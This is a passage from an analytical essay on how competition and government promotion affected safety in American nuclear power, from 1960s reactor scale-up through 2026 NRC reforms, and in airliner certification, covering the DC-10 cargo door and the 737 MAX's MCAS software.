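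Wise writes that Karl Cohen, GE's most distinguished nuclear expert, suggested in 1963 that the company scale up more slowly, solving the problems at each reactor size before moving to the next. Management did not take his advice. In 1966, with Oyster Creek still unfinished, GE contracted to build two reactors of 1,065 megawatts each for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer in coal country.

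Orders then multiplied. Walker and Wellock count 4 orders in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968. (Walker's earlier book gives 7 for 1965.) In 1967 nuclear plants made up 49 per cent of the generating capacity that utilities ordered. Cheap contracts were only one cause. Utilities had begun to share power across connected networks, so a company could build a huge plant and sell the power it did not need. Coal was also becoming more expensive, and the campaign against air pollution threatened to add to its cost.

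GE was counting on learning from one plant to the next, but there was no time between plants to learn. Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969, six years after it was ordered. In those six years the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that utilities had ordered 70,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by the time the first full-scale plants were running. A large part of the industry had therefore committed itself before it could learn from those plants.

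The AEC's reviewers could not keep up. From 1965 to 1970 their licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent while their numbers grew by about 50 per cent, so each had four to five times as much work. The applications were also harder to review because the designs were new. The average time to review a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

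### Why size weakened the last defence

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops because its radioactive material continues to decay. Water must keep flowing through the core, which holds the fuel, to carry this decay heat away. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, an emergency system was supposed to pump in more. If that system also failed, the core could melt.

Experts were confident that the public would be safe even if everything inside a small reactor went wrong. The whole reactor sat inside a containment building, usually a thick shell of steel or concrete. This building was an independent defence that would hold in the radioactive material.

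Larger cores made the containment building less reliable as a barrier. They produced more decay heat, but manufacturers did not enlarge the buildings in proportion, which left less room to absorb the heat and pressure. A big enough mass of molten fuel might melt through the steel vessel around the core and then through the building's concrete floor. Engineers called this the China syndrome, from the idea that the fuel would be heading down through the earth toward China. The fuel might also cause a steam explosion if it hit water, or release gases that exploded.

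Containment was therefore no longer an independent safeguard, because it could be counted on to hold only if the emergency cooling worked. Public safety now depended on pumps and pipes that nobody had tested in a real accident.

The ACRS reached this conclusion in the summer of 1966, while reviewing two large reactors, Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2. GE and Westinghouse had no sure way to cope with a melted core, and offered better emergency cooling instead. The committee approved both plants but drafted a strongly worded letter asking the AEC for more reliable cooling and a vigorous research programme. Members hoped the research would lead within two years to reactors that could survive a meltdown even if the cooling failed.

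In November 1965 the ACRS had already sent Seaborg a similar letter, about the small chance that a reactor's steel vessel would burst. The AEC published that letter with its own reassuring statement attached, and manufacturers accused the committee of inventing theoretical problems. This time the ACRS showed its draft to the AEC first. On 8 September 1966 the commissioners asked the committee not to send it. Seaborg feared that it would hurt the industry, and others worried that it would help opponents of Indian Point. Seaborg proposed a task force to study the question. Several ACRS members objected that they had approved the two reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee agreed to hold it back.

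### The Ergen report

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the task force. Six of the other eleven members came from industry, and Ergen warned the ACRS that the result might be too optimistic. The AEC had asked for a report in about two months, but it took a year.

The task force published its findings in October 1967. It acknowledged that if a core melted, nobody could be certain that existing containment buildings would hold. If the largest cooling pipe broke and the emergency cooling failed, molten fuel would probably get through the containment between a few hours and a few days later. No official source had publicly admitted this before.

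The members nevertheless concluded that existing emergency cooling was good enough to rely on. A minority, including Ergen, thought many of the conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact" and considered dissenting before the others agreed to revisions. The task force recommended only a small research effort on the idea the ACRS cared about most, a reactor that could survive a meltdown. The AEC issued a press release that gave no hint of the findings. It also withdrew the report's official number, which made copies harder to find.

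Emergency cooling was now the main protection, so the obvious next step was to test it. Since the early 1960s, the AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho in which researchers would deliberately let the cooling water escape. In 1963 it hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965, but by early 1970 it expected the decisive experiments to begin in late 1974. The contractor managed the project badly, and the AEC changed the design halfway through and imposed strict quality standards on construction.

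Safety research was also short of money. The White House budget office asked why research costs should keep rising when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe. The AEC replied that many safety issues were unresolved. But it was more eager to develop the fast breeder, which Seaborg called "a priority national goal", and moved funds towards it. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Raymond Fraley, the ACRS's executive secretary, had described the situation in 1967: "Hopefully there is considerable margin but this has yet to be proven."

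### Ninety per cent of the water

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small preliminary tests, which they called semiscale. They heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it escaped through the break. Engineers had not foreseen this with the methods they used to predict how a reactor would behave.

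The model was a poor copy of a power station. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, which gave the water fewer ways to reach the core. The tests therefore did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant, but they showed that the predictions behind the case for licensing large reactors could be badly wrong.

Researchers at Oak Ridge also found problems when they heated the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Manufacturers had said the tubes would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but they became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950. If the tubes shatter, the core can collapse into a heap that water cannot cool.

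Harold Price, the AEC's head of regulation, told the ACRS in March 1971 that the staff was no longer sure it could vouch for the cooling systems of several plants awaiting permits. He gave a group of senior staff a month to report and wanted no public discussion in the meantime. The group's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, then learned that the laboratory had dismantled the test model to build a better one, and that eight of the twelve people working on supporting research in Idaho were about to lose their jobs for lack of money.

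The AEC told the Joint Committee only after two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page on 26 May. On 19 June, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim rules. Fuel tubes had to stay below 2,300 degrees in an accident, and designers had to assume that the emergency water injected in the first phase would be lost. Some plants would have to run at slightly lower power, from about 2 per cent less at Indian Point to 7 or 8 per cent less at two reactors in Florida.

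These limits were costly, and the AEC imposed them over the industry's objections, so they count as caution. But their timing had other causes. The Joint Committee was to open hearings on licensing three days later, the boards that ruled on individual reactors needed reassurance, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder. Walker concludes that the AEC acted so fast "primarily for political reasons" and turned a worrying technical question into a public relations disaster. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics, called for a halt to new operating licences, and the loss of trust contributed to the much stricter regulation of the 1970s. Walker adds that the cooling questions eventually proved solvable, given time and money.

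### Rivalry or promotion?

One reading of these fifteen years is that the manufacturers' rivalry overrode caution. GE rejected Cohen's advice the same year it decided to sell at a loss to catch Westinghouse, and Westinghouse copied its terms. The two then stayed close, with GE winning nine orders to Westinghouse's six in 1966, eight to thirteen in 1967, and nine to five in 1968. Armstrong's model predicts the worst shortcuts when rivals are this evenly matched. Jim Young, who had managed GE's nuclear department, admitted in 1977 that "the whole industry allowed the technology to move too fast" and that the emphasis had been on competitive costs. He was speaking in hindsight but had little reason to invent the charge.

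Rivalry explains the low prices and the jump in size well, but it is a weaker explanation for the industry's attitude to safety research. The manufacturers agreed with one another that such research was mostly unnecessary, rather than skimping on it for fear that a competitor would get ahead. In February 1968 their representatives told the ACRS and the AEC's staff that current designs were safe enough without major new work. A firm that would like to be careful but fears being undercut should welcome a rule that binds its rivals too, yet these firms resisted such rules together. They may simply have believed in their designs. They also had a common competitor in coal, and the Price-Anderson Act had limited what they stood to lose.

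The alternative reading is that government promotion mattered more than competition between manufacturers. The Detroit reactor got its permit seven years before Oyster Creek, at a time when no manufacturer was threatening to take another's orders. The government paid for much of the early research, and without the liability law there might have been no large reactor business for GE and Westinghouse to compete for. Gillespie and colleagues call the federal role "instrumental". Government officials also made the decisions that most directly disregarded safety advice. They overruled the ACRS in 1956, held back its letter in 1966, and cut the research budget while the reactors grew.

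Federal promotion alone did not produce the boom. Eight years of it had brought 14 reactors by 1962, and orders surged only after the manufacturers cut their prices sharply. Oyster Creek received no direct AEC subsidy. Most likely, federal money and liability cover made the manufacturers' competition for sales possible, and that competition then determined how big the reactors became and how quickly utilities bought them.

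The AEC could have held every manufacturer to a smaller reactor size until the emergency cooling tests were done, and neither GE nor Westinghouse would have lost an order to the other, so their rivalry does not explain why nobody stopped the race. The AEC did sometimes impose limits for safety. Its staff opposed the Bodega Bay reactor in 1964 because of the earthquake risk, it kept reactors out of big cities although utilities wanted to build there, and in 1967 it issued stricter guidelines for reactor vessels despite the industry's complaints. But it chose not to wait for the cooling tests. I give that choice more weight than the rivalry because the AEC could have imposed a common limit and had been told of the danger.

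Competition did affect the AEC indirectly. Its officials feared that delays would interrupt the boom and that extra safety equipment would make reactors more expensive than coal plants, which reactor rules could not slow. Foreign competition, which had done much to start the programme, is not among the reasons Walker records for withholding the letter in 1966 or rushing out the rules in 1971.

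## How nuclear power was slowed, and the drive to speed it up again

In July 1971, a month after the AEC issued its interim cooling rules, a federal appeals court took away some of the agency's control over the pace of licensing. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, a new law that required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC had relied on reports from utilities and other agencies, and wanted to limit its own review to radiation. The court ruled that the AEC must write its own environmental impact statement for each plant and cover other kinds of damage too.

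Licensing stopped for 18 months while the AEC worked out how to comply. The AEC could have appealed the ruling, but that August President Nixon replaced Seaborg with James Schlesinger, an economist who supported the president's environmental policy. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, credits Schlesinger and another new commissioner with the decision to accept it. In October Schlesinger told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to "fight the industry's political, social and commercial battles".

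The triangle in Benson's title is the alliance of utilities, the AEC and the Joint Committee, which had promoted nuclear power since 1954. The alliance broke up over the next six years. In January 1972, after criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the AEC opened public hearings on emergency cooling. They lasted 18 months and produced 20,000 pages of testimony. During the hearings, critics accused the AEC of suppressing its engineers' doubts and intimidating staff who disagreed. Afterwards, the AEC adopted new cooling standards and, unusually, applied them to plants that already had licences.

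The damage to the AEC's credibility helped persuade Congress to abolish it, so that safety regulators would no longer work for an agency with a duty to promote the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975. Two years later Congress abolished the Joint Committee and gave its powers to committees less friendly to the industry.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water because of equipment failure and operator error, and part of its core melted. People living nearby received an average radiation dose equal to about two days of natural background radiation, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing licences until February 1980 while its staff dealt with the emergency and reviewed the rules.

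### What the longer reviews achieved

A utility needed a construction permit to start building and an operating licence to run the finished plant. Benson measured how long the AEC and the NRC took to process each, and compared applications from before and after the Calvert Cliffs ruling.

| Mean length of review, in months | Construction permit | Operating licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved before the ruling | 14 | 21 |
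| Under review at the time of the ruling | 40 | 46 |
| Filed after the ruling | 33 | 82 |

The ruling probably caused part of the increase, but reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s. Operating reviews also kept lengthening through the 1970s, long after the agency had learned to write environmental statements. Some of the 82 months was waiting, because the staff reviewed the operating application while the plant was still under construction. If the builders stopped work, the review took longer.

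Builders also had to follow guidance that was still growing and changing. In 1973 the AEC's staff issued 36 new guides to the design and construction of nuclear plants, and in 1978 the NRC's staff revised 30.

Opponents rarely won their arguments at the hearings. Benson cites a 1979 study by Linda Cohen, who found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections to construction permits and upheld only four major ones. Even so, permits took about 11 months longer when someone had raised an objection about preventing or containing accidents. Cohen concluded that regulators' own uncertainty about safety was the main cause of delay. If so, the delays of the 1970s arose partly because utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors in the 1960s before anyone had tested the emergency cooling.

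State governments became more involved later, mostly at the operating stage. When a state filed many more documents than usual (one standard deviation more), the operating licence took about 9 per cent longer. After the ruling, politically liberal states were much more likely to take part. The states' main concern was often evacuation rather than the reactor. New York State and Suffolk County fought the Shoreham plant because they thought Long Island could not be evacuated in an emergency.

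Benson then asked whether the delay had made reactors safer. Owners must report events such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment, and Benson counted these reports for 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. After adjusting for a reactor's age and size, the builder's experience and state politics, Benson found that a 1 per cent longer operating-licence review was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer reports. That implies 42 per cent fewer reports for a review that takes 82 months instead of 21. Neither the length of the construction-permit review nor the amount of state opposition had any apparent connection with later incidents.

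Benson warns that the data cannot establish cause. A cautious utility, for example, might both take longer over its application and run its plant more carefully. Most of the reported events were also minor, so they are weak evidence about the risk of a meltdown. Because the comparison only measures differences between plants, it cannot detect the benefit of a rule that applied to every plant, such as the new cooling standards. The reviews may therefore have achieved more than the 0.4 per cent suggests, or much less.

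Some states broke up their electricity monopolies, and utilities there sold reactors to companies that competed to sell power. In the same data, those reactors had about a sixth fewer incident reports than the ones that stayed with traditional utilities. Benson thinks the new owners ran their plants better because they had stronger financial incentives. This result is also only a correlation, but it fits the argument of Askell and colleagues that competition can favour safety when a company bears the losses from its own failures, as a reactor's owner does when an unexpected shutdown stops its income.

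### A temptation, or a bad investment?

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes nuclear power as a technology that several countries turned down, giving up large benefits. It estimates that if the United States got another fifth of its electricity from reactors instead of coal, it would save $20 per megawatt-hour, or $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 premature deaths annually. It concludes, "Technological development is not inevitable."

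The $16 billion depends on reactors being much cheaper than they are. The investment bank Lazard puts the cost of electricity from a new American reactor at $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour, against $65 to $159 for coal and $44 to $73 for natural gas. AI Impacts gets a competitive price by assuming looser regulation and, in one calculation, South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of American ones. Even then, replacing gas would save almost nothing. The health and climate benefits would still be large, but they would go to the public, and a utility cannot charge for them. An American utility therefore has little financial reason to build a reactor today.

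The claim is stronger if regulation caused the high costs. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts blames stricter rules, especially those that changed during construction, but is uncertain why the NRC tightened them.

Costs also rose for reasons other than regulation. Utilities often started building before they had a finished design, which Benson notes is a common explanation for mishaps and overruns. GE and Westinghouse had sold some early plants at a loss, so part of the later increase may just be the end of those discounts.

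Demand was weakening too. Poberejsky and Gex believe that Three Mile Island was the turning point, but they acknowledge that electricity use was growing too slowly to absorb all the planned reactors, and that coal was taking much of the market. Before the accident, new orders had already dried up and about 40 per cent of all cancellations had occurred. In Washington State, a public power agency's attempt to build five plants on three sites with three different designs ended in the second-largest municipal bond default in American history.

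The accident may still have made the industry's problems much worse. Utilities abandoned 32 half-built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before then. But Benson attributes many of these decisions to high interest rates, lower demand forecasts and large cost overruns, which would have hurt the industry even without the accident.

To separate the effects, Poberejsky and Gex compared the United States with a weighted mix of other countries. They estimate that without the accident it would have about 200 more reactors today. The method works only if nothing else made the United States diverge from those countries at about the same time, and the fall in orders before 1979 suggests that something did. When they add the effect of lost research, their estimate implies a grid with nearly five times its present capacity. By their own account, demand was too weak for the plants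 already on order, so it is hard to see who would have bought so much electricity.

The American case is therefore poor evidence that a country resisted a valuable technology. Regulators made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but by the late 1970s many utilities had good financial reasons to stop ordering them.

### France, Italy and Germany

Europe provides better evidence. After the oil crisis of 1973, the French government announced a huge reactor programme, the Messmer Plan, without public or parliamentary debate. Large protests followed, but they achieved much less than protests elsewhere, and France came to produce about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power.

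Italy had four nuclear plants when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986. In a referendum the next year, the anti-nuclear side won between 70 and 80 per cent of the vote on each of three technical questions, and Italy had shut all four plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called the shutdown a terrible mistake that had cost over €50 billion, and started planning new reactors. Then an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, and 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected the plan.

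High construction costs can explain why a country doesn't order a new reactor, but not why it closes a working one. Lazard estimates that an existing American plant produces electricity for about $29 per megawatt-hour, less than almost any new source. Germany also closed working plants after Fukushima. According to an estimate reported by AI Impacts, shutting half of them added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of generating electricity and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and air pollution from the replacement plants caused about 1,100 deaths a year. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth an estimated $0.2 billion a year.

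German and Italian voters and politicians gave up something valuable to avoid a danger, so these closures count as caution, even though the German one probably did more harm than good. They support the choice account. France and Italy had access to the same technology but reached opposite results, largely because of who got to decide. A French government could commit the country to nuclear power before opponents had organised, whereas Italy held a referendum just after a disaster.

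Political power was more scattered in America. Benson cites three political scientists who compare the country with Japan and argue that the American constitution gives opponents many chances to block a project, including at the state and local level.

But neither Italy nor Germany was in a technology race. A country that closes its reactors pays more for electricity, but it can replace the lost power with gas, coal or imports, and no rival gains a decisive lead over it. Both closures are consistent with the theory of Barnett and colleagues, who say restraint is easy when a substitute exists.

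### Eighteen months for a licence

The American government now says it faces foreign rivals. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power, including Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC. The White House's summary of that order, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, promises to reduce dependence on foreign technology and "help our country compete with hostile foreign powers". It blames the lack of new reactors on an "overly risk-averse culture" and sets a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity, from about 100 gigawatts to 400, by 2050.

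Electricity demand was the other reason. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, a Reuters report (Murphy, 2026), attributes that demand to electric vehicles, data centres and cryptocurrency mining. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centres and energy projects, including the Idaho National Laboratory, where several companies were preparing test reactors.

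These public justifications are weaker evidence of motive than the private minutes from the 1960s, because a president who only wanted to help the nuclear industry could have given the same reasons.

The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may keep running. It also requires the agency to weigh the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security alongside safety. This partly reverses the separation that Congress made when it abolished the AEC. The change began with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with bipartisan support. In January 2025 the NRC revised its mission statement to recognise its role in enabling nuclear technology.

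Reviews have become faster. TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, received a construction permit for its reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, after 18 months instead of the 27 the NRC had planned. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, expected two other permits to take 17 and 18.5 months. All three times are longer than the 14-month average before Calvert Cliffs, but roughly half the average for applications filed after it.

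### The rules and the November deadline

The order also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. In March its officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By May they had finished five of 27 planned rules, and the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some would be late. The staff was working on 33 rules at once, when it normally handles three to six a year. In Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026), Nieh said the agency was not rushing its work, and attributed the delays partly to the time needed to answer public comments and get each rule through a White House review.

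By September the overhaul was expected to run "well into next year". Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 28 rules on a schedule dated 1 September, with 15 due after the deadline. Of these 15, the most important cover microreactors, environmental reviews, radiation protection and the licensing of reactors in general, and the NRC expected to publish them in January and February 2027.

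Some of the late rules would loosen safety requirements. The NRC is reconsidering its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer, and its requirement that plants keep doses as low as they reasonably can. When the NRC (2026) proposed its main licensing rule in July, Nieh said it would remove "unnecessary conservatism".

The NRC did finish several changes in the autumn. An October rule lets companies use test data from reactors built under Energy Department or military programmes to support applications for commercial plants. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor. Another October rule is meant to settle most disputed licensing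 hearings in about a year.

In November the NRC issued a new rule for the ACRS, the expert committee whose warnings the AEC had overridden in 1956 and held back in 1966. The rule confines the committee to safety-significant questions, especially those about "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. It also ends compulsory ACRS review of licence renewals and stops the committee from starting general safety studies without the commissioners' approval. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless serious objections force the NRC to withdraw it.

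The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Each renewal saves only a little time, which the NRC estimates at 87.5 hours of review, according to Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the rule. The limit on general studies could matter more. In 1966 the committee warned of a weakness shared by all large reactors, and outside experts may find it harder to raise such a problem if they first need permission from the agency they advise.

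Faster licensing has not yet produced a rush of orders. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, and by mid-November it had received no applications under them. Gayed reports that shares in the reactor developers NuScale and Oklo fell by about 70 per cent between the start of the year and 1 December. Eight months is a short time in this industry, and share prices fall for many reasons, but both facts fit the view that cost and demand hold back nuclear power at least as much as its regulator does.

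### Four reactors by the Fourth of July

Another of the May 2025 orders directed the Energy Department to help at least three test reactors reach criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself. The department authorised these reactors itself, so the companies did not have to wait for an NRC licence.

Four reactors reached criticality by the 4 July deadline, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* (2026). Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was first, on 4 June, followed by Valar Atomics' Ward 250 on 18 June, Deployable Energy's Unity on 30 June and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X on 4 July. Ward 250 is in Utah and the others are at the Idaho National Laboratory.

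Nuclear News called this a "closely watched race", and the companies did compete for attention and investment. A reactor that started up on 5 July would have missed much of the publicity. But the government had chosen the date for its symbolism, and no foreign competitor was about to reach the same goal. Only three of the ten companies that the department originally selected met the deadline: Antares, Valar and Aalo. Deployable Energy was not among the original ten.

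The tests were also a long way from deployment. Antares and Aalo ran theirs at zero power, meaning the chain reaction produced almost no heat, and the Energy Department expects the first electricity from the programme in 2027. A reactor at zero power accumulates very little of the radioactive material that makes an accident dangerous, so rushing such a test puts the public at far less risk than rushing a power station would. The risk could grow if the NRC relies too heavily on these tests when it licenses commercial plants.

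### Can the NRC still refuse?

Critics have mainly questioned whether the NRC can still say no. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argued in September 2026 that the orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency, partly because it must now submit rule changes to the White House. Trump has also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told a Senate subcommittee that the NRC had stopped publishing some of the commissioners' votes, which makes its decisions harder for outsiders to check.

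Nieh rejects the charge, telling Murphy that "there is no reduction in our independence". He said the NRC would take longer than 18 months if a safety question required it, and that "we will not issue a decision if it's not safe". In its review of the order's first year, the NRC (2026) called itself "built for speed without sacrificing safety" and wrote that "America races to meet its energy future".

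The permits issued so far do not show whether faster reviews make reactors less safe. Benson found no connection between the length of a construction-permit review and later incidents, so TerraPower's quick permit may not have reduced safety. Benson did find a connection for the operating-licence review, in which NRC staff examine the finished design and set limits on how the owner may run the plant. TerraPower has not yet reached that review, and when it does, it will have a nearly finished reactor that earns nothing until the NRC approves it.

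## Airliners: the DC-10, the 737 MAX and the falling accident rate

An aircraft manufacturer also brings its regulator a nearly finished product that earns nothing until it is approved. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each design before an airline may carry passengers in it. Airlines order years ahead, so customers are already waiting when the manufacturer seeks approval, and a rival is usually offering them something similar. Flying has nevertheless become very safe. Competition and safety have coexisted better here than in most industries, with the DC-10 and the 737 MAX as two notorious exceptions.

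### A cargo door over Windsor

In the late 1960s McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed each set out to build a three-engined wide-body airliner for largely the same customers. Lockheed's L-1011 fell behind when Rolls-Royce, which made its engines, went bankrupt in February 1971. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 entered service that August, eight months before the L-1011.

The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards. This left more room for freight, but air pressure inside the aircraft pushed outwards on the doors in flight, and only the latches kept them shut. A baggage handler could force the handle shut when the latches had not fully closed. On 12 June 1972 this happened on an American Airlines DC-10, and the rear cargo door blew off over Windsor, Ontario. As the hold lost its air, the pressure in the cabin above broke part of the floor and damaged the control cables running through it. The captain managed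 to land, and all 67 people on board survived.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, recommended a door lock that nobody could close incorrectly, and vents to stop the floor collapsing. FAA staff drafted an airworthiness directive, a public order that airlines must obey. But the FAA's head, John Shaffer, agreed informally with Jackson McGowen, who ran McDonnell Douglas's airliner division, that the company would ask airlines to modify the doors and the FAA would not issue the order. The same month, Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, which built the fuselage, warned in a memo that more doors would come open over the next twenty years and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. His superiors did not pass the warning on, partly because Convair might have had to pay for the changes.

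On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew out soon after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. Factory records wrongly stated that workers had strengthened the door's lock. After the crash, the FAA made the door changes compulsory.

Competition with Lockheed gave McDonnell Douglas a strong reason to avoid a public airworthiness directive. Such a directive usually concerns a single design, so it hurts one competitor and helps the other, whereas a limit on reactor size would have affected both GE and Westinghouse. Shaffer did not have this commercial motive, yet he rejected the slower course, which required only that he sign an order his staff had already written.

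### One airline's order

By 2010 Boeing and the European company Airbus sold nearly all the world's large airliners. That December Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. Boeing's competing aircraft, the 737, dated from 1967, and the company had been considering an all-new replacement since 2005. James Albaugh, who ran the airliner division, told employees in January 2011 that it was "really hard to come up with a compelling business case" for putting new engines on the 737. He preferred to build a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

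A single customer changed Boeing's mind, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In the spring of 2011 the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, telephoned Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbuses, half of them A320neos, but also committed to 100 re-engined 737s that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August with commitments for 496 aircraft. An industry analyst estimated at the time that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop and a new aircraft around $10 billion.

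Competitive pressure clearly determined which aircraft Boeing built, but that alone does not make the decision reckless. Airbus had also put new engines on an old design, and completely new designs have their own dangers. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787, a completely new design, worldwide in January 2013 after two battery incidents. The choices that mattered most for safety came after that decision, within the MAX programme.

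One of the programme's main goals was to let pilots of the previous 737 move to the MAX without simulator training. This would help Boeing keep its customers, because an airline that switched to Airbus would have to retrain its pilots. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing almost $400 million.

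By July 2014, Boeing was telling the public that pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA provisionally agreed two years later, in August 2016, and estimated that pilots could complete the computer-based course it had approved in about two hours.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to correct the handling. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. When this angle grew too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

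The aircraft had a sensor on each side to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not distinguish a dangerously high nose from a broken sensor. Comparing the two readings would have exposed a fault. If the sensor stuck at a high value, MCAS pushed the nose down, and when the pilots pulled it up, the same false reading caused MCAS to push it down again. To stop this, the pilots had to work out what was happening and use two switches that cut the electrical power to the stabiliser.

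An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft, because the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing complained to its supplier about the fault in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020, when it would introduce a larger model, the MAX 10. Meanwhile it kept delivering aircraft with the faulty alert, about 200 of them by October 2018, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines.

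On 28 October 2018 a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air flew to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that a mechanic had just fitted. MCAS pushed the nose down until a third pilot, riding in the spare cockpit seat, told the crew to use the switches. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and 13 minutes after take-off the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

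On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people in total, the same number as the DC-10 crash near Paris.

### Who knew, and who should have told the FAA

Boeing had evidence of the danger six years before the first crash. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Boeing engineers repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that the company had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, which no rule required it to do.

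Engineers also raised the right questions. In December 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed, and nobody then repeated the failure analysis. During a test flight that June, MCAS worked against the pilot's adjustments. An engineer raised the problem of false sensor readings, but Boeing's test pilots discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety," but added that a pilot who fought MCAS could eventually find the aircraft badly out of balance.

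Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the redesign. He told the committee's staff in 2020 that when he approved it, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers.

Some of these engineers were supposed to be acting for the FAA. The agency delegates much of its checking of designs to authorised representatives, who are employed by the manufacturer. Representatives raised the concern about a single sensor in 2015 and the concern about false readings in 2016, but they did so inside Boeing. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said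 they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

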